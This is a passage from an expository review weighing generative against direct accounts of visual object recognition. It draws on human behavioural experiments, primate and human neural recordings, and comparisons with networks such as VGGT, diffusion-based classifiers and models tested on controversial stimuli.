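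This is good evidence that people do more than compare the features of a photograph classifier, but weaker evidence that they simulate cloth. The hybrid used the same simulator, cloth properties and lighting used to make the pictures, and considered only four shapes for each candidate, whereas the direct network had to learn about cloth from pictures of 50 objects. Yildirim and colleagues accept that a direct network could probably learn the task with enough data, but they think it would need more experience of draped objects than people have. The hybrid also leaves a good deal unexplained, since its predictions fell short of the correlation of about 0.80 between one half of the participants and the other. Without cloth, the specially trained network predicted people's accuracy on individual trials as well as the hybrid did.

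The task may also differ from ordinary seeing, because someone comparing three pictures for several seconds may be deliberately turning the objects over in their mind. However, Peters and colleagues describe seeing a shape under cloth as reflexive and automatic, much like seeing the colour of a surface. If that is right, the ability is part of vision and not just of reasoning about pictures.

Peters and colleagues discuss a similar case, two-tone pictures known as Mooney images. To make one, an experimenter chooses a brightness threshold and turns every point above it white and every point below it black. With a threshold of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, brightnesses of 130 and 250 both become white, while 126 becomes black. A gradual change in shading across a cheek can therefore turn into a hard edge, and an edge between two light surfaces can disappear. People often still see a vivid three-dimensional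 shape in the result.

Two-tone pictures show that people can recognise objects without the usual cues from texture and shading. The visual system may work out which object, under very harsh lighting, would produce the pattern of black and white, as the generative account holds, or features learned from ordinary images may be robust enough to survive the loss of detail, as the direct account holds. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison of models like the one for cloth.

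### Three-dimensional shape from several views

The direct models in the cloth study had learned to classify separate photographs. People see the same objects from many positions as they move, so perhaps those models had the wrong training. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) confirmed that standard networks do worse than people at matching three-dimensional shapes. They then built networks designed to represent such shapes and compared training on single views with training on multiple views. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that models of this generation could perform as well as people only on objects of the kind they had trained on.

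Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT, a network that takes several images of the same scene and predicts where each camera was and how far away each visible point is, along with its confidence in those distances. In the test, it received two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of a different object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. The researchers did not train it for this. They gave it the images in pairs and chose the image whose pairings gave the lowest confidence, because they expected confidence to be lower when two images have no surface in common.

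On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The human score came from more than 300 people and about 25,000 trials, with objects ranging from chairs to abstract shapes. The network that supplies VGGT's input features, which processes one image at a time, scored only 28.5. People also found trials harder when VGGT was less confident.

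This result weakens the argument from cloth. VGGT goes from images to distances in a single pass, with no renderer, search or built-in knowledge of objects or geometry. A direct network can therefore match people on three-dimensional shape if it is trained on several views of a scene to predict the scene's layout. However, the objects in this test were in plain view, and people can still see shape when a cloth hides every surface. A supporter of generative models could also describe VGGT as amortised inference, since its outputs are facts about the scene that would explain the images.

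The agreement in timing is less informative. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues found the layer of VGGT at which the correct answer appeared and stayed. People took longer on trials where this layer was later, with a correlation of 0.80 across groups of trials. After they controlled for VGGT's confidence, the remaining correlation was only 0.16. They caution that the agreement may only reflect harder problems requiring more processing from both people and VGGT, since people move their eyes back and forth between the pictures and VGGT does not.

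There are also signs that other networks use different information about shape than people do. How much shading and inner contours help people depends on whether they see an object from a usual or an unusual angle. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compares people with three image classifiers and argues that the differences between them suggest the classifiers use a different strategy for recognition. That seems right for those classifiers, but VGGT shows that the result can depend heavily on which network is tested.

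### Learning from one example

People can often learn a new category from a single example. Peters and colleagues describe two tests of this, one favourable to generative models and the other designed to test direct ones. In the first, Lake and colleagues (2015) used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. People saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. People were very good at this, and so was Bayesian Program Learning, a generative model that Lake and colleagues had built.

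Bayesian Program Learning treats a character as a short program for drawing it, made up of pen strokes and the relations between them. It learns from other alphabets how people usually draw strokes and how much the strokes vary from one drawing to the next. If a second example of a character has a longer tail or a slight slant, a system that compares pixels may score it as very different from the first. Bayesian Program Learning can recognise it as another run of the same program. Like people, it can also draw new examples.

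As with naive Bayes, the model's advantage comes largely from its assumptions. These suit handwriting unusually well, because people make letters with a small number of pen strokes. It is much harder to specify how a chair or a face is formed.

In the second test, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used unfamiliar three-dimensional objects. People learned from one or a few images and then had to recognise the objects after changes such as blurring, rotation or the removal of some pixels. Lee and DiCarlo built a large set of direct models by combining the features of existing image networks with simple rules for learning new categories. With fewer than ten examples, people learned faster than the strongest of these models. When both learned from a single clear view, people coped better with the changes than any model did.

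On their benchmark, Lee and DiCarlo found that the direct models of the time fell short. They did not test a generative model, so their results don't show whether one would do better. Direct learning could also become fast through meta-learning, in which engineers train a network on many small learning problems so that it needs only a few examples to adapt to a new one. This would not require a model of how images arise.

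In another study that Peters and colleagues describe, people saw a single unfamiliar shape and drew new members of its category. Their drawings varied widely but had striking features in common. This shows that people can generate examples of a category they have just seen, but not that they do so whenever they recognise something. For example, a person who can draw a cat may not need to draw one mentally to recognise one.

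### Illusions and mental images

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and believes they are equal.

Firestone and Scholl (2016) argue that this is typical, and that beliefs, wishes and emotions affect what people judge but not what they see. Peters and colleagues explain how this supports direct recognition. Measuring the lines immediately changes a person's model of the world, so if seeing relied on that model, the lines should then look equal. Changing vision itself seems to take much more than a new belief. Adults can improve at fine visual judgements, but only after thousands of trials, and the improvement may not carry over even to another part of the visual field.

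However, the visual system could have its own generative model, without access to the person's beliefs. For example, the model of the bear's height had a prior that raised its estimate from 1.6 m to 1.68 m. If someone then measures the bear at exactly 1.6 m, the model will still estimate 1.68 m unless its designer has given it a way to receive the measurement. A persistent illusion therefore shows that some of what a person knows doesn't affect their vision, but it doesn't show what kind of computation vision uses.

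Mental imagery doesn't settle the question either. People with aphantasia report that they can't picture things in their mind, yet they see normally, which suggests that seeing doesn't require consciously imagining scenes. But a visual system could use a generative model without producing conscious images, much as the bear model can compute a height without drawing a bear. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2023 symposium *How does the brain combine generative models and direct discriminative computations*, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris presented two possibilities. People may be able to form mental images because they need a generative model to see, or the ability may be unrelated to seeing and even interfere with it.

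### Which findings separate the accounts?

Fast recognition, persistent illusions and normal sight without imagery fit both accounts, provided the generative one allows for amortised inference and a model that beliefs don't influence. Slower responses to difficult images rule out only recognition in a fixed single pass. The findings on cloth and on learning from one example distinguish the accounts better, because researchers compared people with particular models and some of the models failed. But those failures count only against direct recognition with a certain kind of training, and VGGT's success with visible shapes shows how much difference better training can make. At present the cloth results are the best behavioural reason to think that people model how scenes produce images, but a direct network trained on several views would be a much stronger rival in that comparison than AlexNet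 was.

A more direct test is to make the evidence less reliable and see whether people rely more on what they expect. In the bear example, doubling the measurement error to 10 pixels moves the best estimate from 1.68 m to 1.8 m, halfway between what the image suggests and the average for bears. A system that uses a prior properly should make this shift without retraining.

Divya Subramanian, John Pearson and Marc Sommer reported an experiment of this kind with two rhesus monkeys at the Vision Sciences Society symposium. Each time the eyes jump to a new point, the image on the retina shifts, and the animal has to judge whether anything in the world has moved as well. The researchers varied two sources of uncertainty. When the uncertainty came from the monkeys' own eye movements, they used their expectations in line with Bayes' rule. When it came from noise in the image, their behaviour went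 against the Bayesian prediction, and the researchers concluded that the monkeys were probably using a discriminative strategy. The same animals therefore seem to have used both methods within a single task.

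## What do recordings from the brain show?

Neuroscientists can record how the brain processes an image from one area to the next and compare the activity in each area with what a model computes. Most of this work concerns the ventral visual stream, the series of areas involved in identifying objects. Signals from the retina pass through the thalamus to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and then through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges in a small part of the visual field. Neurons in IT respond to complex combinations of features, as Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025) explain in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*.

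Signals also travel in the other direction. According to Peters and colleagues, about two-thirds of all possible pairs of visual areas are connected, usually in both directions and at similar densities. So the visual system as a whole is not a feedforward network. But feedback connections could do many things besides compare an image with a prediction.

### How soon is the category available?

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, recorded from more than 300 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The animals looked at grey pictures of 77 objects from eight categories, including faces, vehicles and food. The researchers trained a linear classifier to name the object's category by multiplying the activity at each site by a weight and adding up the results. With 256 sites, the classifier named the category correctly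 in 94 per cent of presentations it had not trained on, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. It identified the exact object 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for guessing.

A classifier could name the category with 70 per cent accuracy from a single 12.5-millisecond window of activity, about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Each site produced an average of only 0.18 spikes in that window, so at least four in five sites were silent. A classifier trained on objects of one size at one position still worked when the objects moved or changed size, with a drop in accuracy of less than 10 per cent. When the researchers sorted the objects into eight random groups, accuracy fell substantially, so the classifier was relying on similarities that IT already represented.

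Direct recognition predicts this pattern, because a series of feedforward stages should make the category available quickly and in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The recordings show what information IT contains at 125 milliseconds but not how the cortex computed it, and amortised inference would produce an equally fast answer. Hung and colleagues could also read an object's approximate position and size from the same neurons. A generative model needs both to render an object, but a direct network that pools over limited areas would also retain some of this information.

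### Do trained networks resemble visual areas?

If the ventral stream recognises objects directly, a network trained to recognise objects might come to resemble it without any training on neural data. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) tested this with recordings from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The animals saw thousands of images of objects in varied positions, sizes and poses, against unrelated backgrounds. For each site, the researchers used some of the images to find the weighted sum of a network's units that best matched the site's responses. They then measured how well the same sum predicted the site's responses to other images.

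The researchers began with thousands of small networks and found that those better at recognising objects also tended to predict IT better. Among networks tuned for recognition, the correlation was 0.78. They then built a larger network that matched human performance on these tasks. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT (the variance not due to random differences between repeated presentations), almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top matched V4 best, predicting 51.7 per cent of the explainable variance there. HMAX predicted IT no better than a simpler model of V2 did.

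The network and the cortex have more in common than the ability to separate the categories. Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical model that identified every category perfectly. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and explained almost none of the variance in V4. This is good evidence that training for recognition produces features like those in the cortex, though the network leaves about half of the explainable variance in each area unaccounted for.

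### Images that IT solves later

Yamins and colleagues averaged the activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. This hides any changes during that period, which matter for difficult images.

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who saw 25 objects for 150 milliseconds each, sometimes whole and sometimes with only scattered parts visible. At one site that responded most strongly to faces, the response to a whole object peaked before 200 milliseconds, while the responses to two partly visible versions of it peaked at 206 and 248 milliseconds. At the two sites chosen for closer analysis, images with longer response delays tended to be harder for other people to recognise when a masking pattern followed, although the correlation was only 0.37.

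Responses to partly visible objects may be late because a poor image takes longer to drive the neurons, rather than because of extra processing. In *Neural Representation of Ambiguous Visual Objects in the Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Emadi and Esteky (2013) found that neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex responded more weakly and started responding later when images contained added visual noise.

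Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, ruled out this explanation for their images. They tested monkeys and AlexNet on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. They found 266 "challenge" images that the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" images on which the two performed about equally well. While two macaques looked at these images, the researchers recorded from 424 sites in IT and trained classifiers on the activity in each 10-millisecond window. They noted when the classifiers' accuracy first matched the monkeys'. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

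Responses to the two sets of images began at almost the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 milliseconds. At around 150 milliseconds, the neurons fired 17.3 per cent more for the challenge images. So the signal reached IT on time and was strong, but the activity pattern that identifies the object took longer to form. Kar and colleagues note that signals may take 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one stage of the ventral stream to the next, in which case 30 milliseconds would be enough for at least two further stages.

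AlexNet predicted 44.3 per cent of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20 per cent later on, when IT was solving many of the challenge images. AlexNet therefore seems to model the first wave of activity fairly well but later activity poorly.

Kar and DiCarlo later tested whether this extra processing involves the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, they temporarily inactivated part of it in monkeys. Recognition suffered most on images whose objects normally become identifiable late in IT activity, and those objects also became harder to identify from that activity. This is stronger evidence than a delay alone because recognition got worse when the researchers interfered with a possible source of feedback.

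### Why recurrence does not prove a generative model

As with reaction times, direct recognition in a recurrent network can explain the extra processing as well as analysis by synthesis can. A loop that runs for a fixed number of cycles is equivalent to that many feedforward layers with the same weights. Kar and colleagues found that networks of more than 20 layers predicted the late responses 5.8 percentage points better than eight-layer networks did. CORnet, a shallower object classifier with loops, also did better than the eight-layer networks, and none of these networks rendered an image.

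The recurrent version of AlexNet that can recognise partly hidden objects shows how a loop might do this without rendering. It has an attractor network, which stores the feature patterns of whole objects as stable states and moves any other pattern towards one of them. Suppose that for a chair the units for legs, seat and back are on (+1) and the unit for fur is off (−1). The network gives each pair of units a weight of +1 if they agree in the stored pattern and −1 if they disagree. If something hides the back of the chair, the unit for "back" starts at −1. It receives +1 each from "legs", "seat" and "fur" (for "fur", a weight of −1 times a state of −1 is +1). The total of 3 switches it on, which completes the pattern. A pattern further from the stored one may need more cycles, which would explain the delay.

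An attractor network stores which features occur together, and a supporter of generative models could call this a kind of prior. Peters and colleagues suggest that when a classifier's lateral connections fill in edges, this might count as "emergent local generative inference". However, an attractor network has no model of how a chair and the thing in front of it jointly produce an image. Feedback could also direct attention or help the visual system learn, so the effect of inactivating the prefrontal cortex does not show that this region sends predictions.

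### Do face patches invert a graphics program?

The most detailed neural evidence for the generative account comes from the face patches, small regions of macaque IT where neurons respond mainly to faces. Freiwald and Tsao recorded responses there to 175 images of 25 people in seven poses. In patches ML and MF, the responses depend mostly on pose. In AL, further forward, they still depend on pose but are similar for mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. In AM, further forward still, they depend mainly on who the person is.

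Yildirim and colleagues compared these patches with two types of network. The first was their inverse graphics network from 2020, which isolates the face and then estimates the shape, texture, pose and lighting that a graphics program would need to produce it. The second was VGG, trained on millions of photographs to identify people. For each patch and each corresponding layer, the researchers measured the similarity between responses to every pair of images, then calculated how much those similarities depended on pose, mirror symmetry and identity. Across the three levels, the results for the inverse graphics network correlated with those from the brain at 0.96, compared with 0.36 for VGG.

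The correlation of 0.96 is less precise than it looks, because it summarises just three coefficients at each of three levels. But the network also reproduced the order of the patches, whereas VGG's last two layers were almost indistinguishable from each other. Activity in ML and MF most closely resembled maps of the colour and orientation of the face's visible surfaces, which the graphics program produces as an intermediate step. Yildirim and colleagues also tested variational autoencoders, which have no graphics program and did not reproduce the full pattern. So the result supports the specific latent variables of three-dimensional shape and texture, rather than generative training in general.

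*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler explanation for AL. The researchers found the same similarity between mirror-image views in networks trained only to recognise objects, even when the training images contained no faces. It also appeared for chairs and aeroplanes. On an index with a maximum of 1, it rose from below 0.1 in AlexNet's convolutional layers to above 0.6 in the next layer. An untrained AlexNet showed no such rise.

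Farzmahdi and colleagues trace the effect to two steps. Many objects have matching left and right halves, so a network that learns to recognise them responds to a mirrored image with a mirrored map of features. Later units then pool over the whole map, which removes the difference between left and right. For example, a feature with strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 from left to right in one profile has strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 in the other, and both sets add up to 0.9. A network can therefore respond in the same way to the two profiles without representing anything about three-dimensional faces.

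Farzmahdi and colleagues found this symmetry in VGG-type networks too, although Yildirim and colleagues say that no layer of VGG responds as AL does. Both may be right, because the index measures the symmetry of the differences between views, not their size. VGG depended less on pose than the real patches did, which was one of the main reasons it fitted them poorly.

Recognition networks seem to match ML least well. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle* compared various classification networks with results from four earlier experiments on monkeys. The higher layers reproduced many properties of AM, but no single layer reproduced all the tested properties of ML. This gives the inverse graphics account an advantage in ML, provided that the earlier experiments sampled typical neurons there. *Evidence for efficient inverse graphics in the human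 brain* (Calbick, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same sequence of computations in human recordings.

Even a perfect match would not show that the face patches contain a graphics program. The network performs amortised inference, so it needs the program only for training, and the brain could have learned a similar mapping in another way, such as by seeing faces from several angles. The recordings are therefore better evidence of which latent variables the brain estimates than of how it estimates them.

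At the Vision Sciences Society symposium in 2023, Doris Tsao, who helped map the face patches, said that experimental evidence for a generative model in the visual system was still lacking. Tsao's laboratory planned to record from several patches at once while subjects saw ambiguous images, degraded images, and images that arise in the brain itself, as in dreams. If the patches reach one interpretation together with the help of feedback, that would support a generative model better than a resemblance between layers does.

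### Do feedback signals carry predictions?

Predictive coding requires some neurons to signal the difference between the image and a prediction. Researchers can look for them by testing whether activity increases when an animal sees something unexpected, but an increase could have other causes. A neuron may respond less to an expected image because it has adapted to it through repetition, and a surprising image may attract attention. The stronger firing that Kar and colleagues found for challenge images is also ambiguous. It could be a prediction error, but they suggest that it may simply come from extra input through recurrent circuits, and they had no separate measure of the cortex's predictions.

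A more specific prediction is that neurons that respond to similar features should suppress each other. In a generative model, once one edge accounts for a patch of the image, a nearly identical edge is no longer needed. Peters and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chettih and Harvey as evidence that this suppression happens in V1. But direct networks can include a similar kind of suppression, dividing each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours to keep responses within a useful range.

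When people judge a series of images, they often give too much weight to the early ones and become overconfident. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Ralf Haefner proposed that this happens because decision areas send their current expectation back to sensory areas within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which biases how those sensory areas process later images. Such feedback should make sensory neurons vary together from trial to trial in a particular way, a pattern Haefner reported finding. Haefner argues that attention or learning would not easily explain these results. They are good evidence that expectations reach sensory areas, at least in laboratory tasks that require a decision.

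In their experiment on eye movements, Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer recorded from the monkeys' frontal eye field, an area that receives information about both vision and planned eye movements. Neural activity there predicted the monkeys' behaviour when that behaviour went against Bayes' rule, but not when it followed the rule. The researchers found only the direct strategy in this area, though the Bayesian computation may take place elsewhere.

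Pattern completion in V1 also has two possible explanations. When one object partly hides another, some V1 neurons in monkeys respond as if the hidden edge were visible, usually after a slight delay. Peters and colleagues describe how a generative model would produce this response, with higher areas inferring the whole object and sending information about the hidden part back to V1. Alternatively, V1 neurons that respond to aligned edges may have learned to excite each other, because edges in the world tend to continue.

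When an obstacle hides part of an object, people tend to see its lines continue smoothly and its shape completed symmetrically, even when they know that the hidden part looks different. If higher brain areas sent down all the information they held about the object, the completed shape should match what the person knows. Local connections explain the mismatch more easily, although a generative system might also keep later information from correcting some early conclusions.

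### Activity in the dark and during mental imagery

Neurons in the visual cortex remain active in complete darkness. One version of the generative account makes a precise prediction about this activity. If the activity represents beliefs about the scene, in the dark it should represent the prior, because there is no image to change it. The prior also equals the average posterior over all the images an animal normally sees:

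Σ_o P(z|o) P(o) = P(z)

Suppose that in the forest, 80 per cent of images leave a viewer 99 per cent sure that a bear is real, and the other 20 per cent leave the viewer 54 per cent sure. The average is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9, which is the prior probability that a bear in the forest is real. So if neurons represent probabilities in a suitably linear way, their activity in the dark should match their average activity during natural vision. The match should improve as a young animal learns what the world is like.

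Berkes and colleagues tested this in 2011 by recording from the visual cortex of ferrets at different ages. Peters and colleagues report that the ferrets' spontaneous activity changed after the animals opened their eyes and eventually became statistically indistinguishable from their average activity during vision. This result is impressive because the theory predicts both what the spontaneous activity should match and how the match should develop.

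Direct networks might produce something similar. Random noise from the retina or from individual neurons takes on structure as it passes through trained connections, and that structure changes with learning. Peters and colleagues say it is an open question whether this noise would resemble average visual activity, or resemble it more closely with learning. The result favours the generative account until someone shows that it would do so in a direct network. However, the result concerns general patterns of activity in the visual cortex, not the recognition of particular objects.

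Researchers can also study visual activity without an image on the retina by asking people to imagine pictures. Models fitted to brain activity recorded while people look at pictures also work to some extent when people imagine pictures or dream, so seeing and imagining share part of a code. But in 2020 Breedlove and colleagues found that parts of the visual cortex respond to different features of seen and imagined objects. This suggests that imagery is not just a weak copy of vision, which would be expected to produce smaller responses to the same features.

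A generative model can explain the difference. When someone sees a bear, the image determines both the high-level description, "bear on the left", and the details of its fur. When someone imagines a bear, the high-level description comes first and the lower levels infer the details from it. The description leaves many details open, so activity in lower areas depends on different things in the two cases. Peters and colleagues report that Breedlove and colleagues could reproduce the differences by treating seeing and imagining as two kinds of inference in one generative model.

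The rival explanation is that imagery begins outside the visual system. Another part of the brain may send signals through the visual areas to help with planning or memory. On this view, the brain still needs a generative model to produce the detailed signals, but recognition does not use it. Activity also varies less between imagined pictures than between seen ones. The best test would be to disable the circuits that produce imagery and see whether people become worse at recognising difficult images.

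### Do generative or direct networks predict brain activity better?

Early comparisons favoured direct networks. By 2024, according to Peters and colleagues, generative networks also predicted activity across the visual cortex well. The main examples are diffusion models, which learn to recover images from random noise. Networks that learn from images without labels, which do not clearly belong to either group, were also predicting it well. Peters and colleagues do not say which kind is best. Diffusion models also receive a description of the image's content, so some of their success may come from that description rather than from modelling how images arise.

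A more basic problem is that the scores may not decide the question, because a network can score well without computing what the neuron computes. Researchers usually predict the response at each recording site with its own weighted sum of the network's units. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's distance, and a network represents only how large the object looks. If the neuron's response correlates at 0.9 with apparent size across the test photographs, the network will explain 81 per cent of the neuron's variance (0.9² = 0.81). Any good vision system, whatever its method, may also need much the same features to describe photographs.

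Direct networks best predict average firing rates in V1, but they miss the variability, changes over time and feedback that generative theories are meant to explain. Supporters of direct recognition can argue that these features are biological details with little effect on what the animal sees, while supporters of the generative account can reply that these features are the inference itself, and that averaging the firing rates removes the evidence for it.

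Images for which the models predict different responses would give a better comparison. The real bear at 20 metres and the teddy at 2 metres look the same size, so a network that represents only apparent size must predict the same response to both. If the background makes the distances clear and the neuron responds differently to the two, the network's prediction is wrong, despite its score of 81 per cent on ordinary photographs.

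## Do machines that model images classify more as people do?

Researchers have to infer how the brain recognises things, but they know how they trained a machine. So they can train one network to model images and another to map images to labels, and see which network's answers are more like people's. This was hardly possible with photographs until around 2023, because only networks that map images to labels could recognise them well. Researchers then began to use text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion as classifiers.

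### Turning an image generator into a classifier

Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned image and adjusts the network to better recover the original from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a caption.

To classify a photograph, a researcher adds noise to it and runs the network once for each candidate label, with that label in the caption. The right label should help the network fill in what the noise has hidden. The researcher measures the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original, repeats the process with fresh noise, and chooses the label with the lowest average error.

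Suppose the photograph shows a gemstone and the labels are "diamond", "glass" and "quartz". With invented numbers, the errors might be:

| Label | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Glass | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Quartz | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The classifier answers "diamond", but the answer depends on how much each noise level counts. If light noise counted ten times as much as each of the others, the averages would be 0.175 for diamond and 0.16 for glass, and the classifier would answer "glass".

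The average error provides an estimate of the likelihood. With suitable weights, a lower error means a higher lower bound on log P(o|z), the kind of bound a variational autoencoder is trained to raise. If every label has the same prior, Bayes' rule then selects the label with the highest likelihood. This method only compares labels and doesn't infer pose or lighting, as the face system does with its graphics engine.

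### Shape, texture and human errors

Experimenters make pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. People nearly always answer "dog", while most direct models classify by texture. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, measured how closely three image generators match people when classifying images. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti produces an image piece by piece and computes the image's likelihood in one pass per label. They tested the models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, for which 90 people had already given 85,120 responses.

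The measure used to compare errors corrects for chance. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80 per cent of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would match on 68 per cent. If they actually match on 84 per cent, which is halfway from 68 to 100, their agreement is 0.5.

| Model | Kind | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Agreement with human errors |
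|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | Generative | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per label | Direct | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per label | Direct | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | Direct | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, a standard classifier | Direct | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
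| ResNet-50, noise in training | Direct | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | Direct | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Individual people have a shape bias between 92 and 99 per cent, so all three generators fall within the human range. However, the measure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A model that named the shape in 30 pictures out of 100, the texture in none and something irrelevant in the other 70 would score 100 per cent. The score also depends on how the experimenter prompts the model. CLIP, which matches images with captions, drops from 80 to 57 per cent with the same weights when it gets 80 captions per label instead of one.

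Jaini and colleagues suspected that the generators' shape bias came from noise. Texture is mostly fine detail, which noise hides before it hides outlines. Among 60 models, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59). When the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise added, its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 per cent.

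So a direct model can close most of the gap with human shape bias without modelling images. But the noisy ResNet-50 also became less accurate on altered images, and its errors agreed less with people's. Shape bias is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is generative or makes the same mistakes as people. Noise can't fully explain shape bias, though, because Parti scored 92 per cent and isn't a diffusion model.

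The agreement with human errors is harder to explain away. Imagen's agreement score of 0.31 was a record at the time, although people agree with one another considerably more. On pictures with conflicting cues, the generators made errors similar to people's, while the direct models made errors similar to each other's. But a version of ViT-22B ranked above Imagen when Jaini and colleagues combined three measures of human-like behaviour. The models also differed in size, training data and language component, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of generating images.

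The generators had weaknesses that people don't share. All three were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they struggled to draw an upside-down dog when asked. Imagen did badly on images that contained only fine detail, which the researchers attributed partly to how they had weighted different noise levels.

They also tried four ambiguous pictures, including the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. When they asked a generator to redraw it as a duck, and then as a rabbit, it put each animal where people see it, facing the right way. This shows that the generators can fit either interpretation to the picture, but not that they would recognise the animals unprompted. Muse, one of the generators in this test, did no better than chance as a classifier. For a bottle with the texture of a bear, its closest reconstruction came from the label "airplane",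 apparently because it couldn't turn the bottle into an airplane and left the picture almost unchanged.

### Images that make models disagree

Good models mostly agree on ordinary photographs, so in *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) made images on which models disagree. For each image, a program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step until, for example, one model classifies the image as a 7 and not a 3, and another does the reverse.

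The program is designed to raise the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, B's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, and B gives 0.85 to 3 and 0.1 to 7, the score is 0.85. Because the models then classify the image as different digits, at least one of them must disagree with a person's classification.

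In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could rate all ten low. The numbers below are average correlations between a model's judgements and each person's. Adversarial training means training a direct model on images altered to fool it, with a limit on either the total change or the change to each pixel.

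| Model of handwritten digits | Kind | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis | Generative | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule Network, judged by reconstruction | Reconstruction | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Pixel similarity to training images | Generative | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Adversarially trained, total change | Direct | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | Direct | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
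| Predictive coding network | Direct, recurrent | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Capsule Network | Direct, recurrent | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Adversarially trained, change per pixel | Direct | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG | Direct | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The winning model, Analysis by Synthesis, has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder best accounts for the image. When the program generated an image that two ordinary direct models classified differently, it usually looked like static to people, even though one model might confidently classify it as a 7 and the other as a 3. When the program generated an image that a direct model and Analysis by Synthesis classified differently, people nearly always saw the digit that Analysis by Synthesis chose.

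Golan and colleagues tested some other explanations. Training a direct model on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs, all labelled as non-digits, did not stop it from detecting digits in static. Neither ten separate direct networks, one per digit, nor features from a network trained on photographs closed the gap. But digits are a favourable case for generative models, as they were for Bayesian Program Learning, and even a crude comparison of pixels came third.

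The second experiment used small colour photographs from ten categories, such as cats, horses and trucks. Analysis by Synthesis does not work on such images, so the Joint Energy Model replaced it. This model is a hybrid that learns both to name the object and to give real images a high probability. Sixty people took part, each judging 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones.

| Model of small photographs | Kind | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
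|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Energy Model | Hybrid | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Adversarially trained, change per pixel | Direct | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Adversarially trained, total change | Direct | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, first trained on a larger set | Direct | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Predictive coding network | Direct, recurrent | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Wide ResNet | Direct | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
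| Pixel similarity to training images | Generative | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

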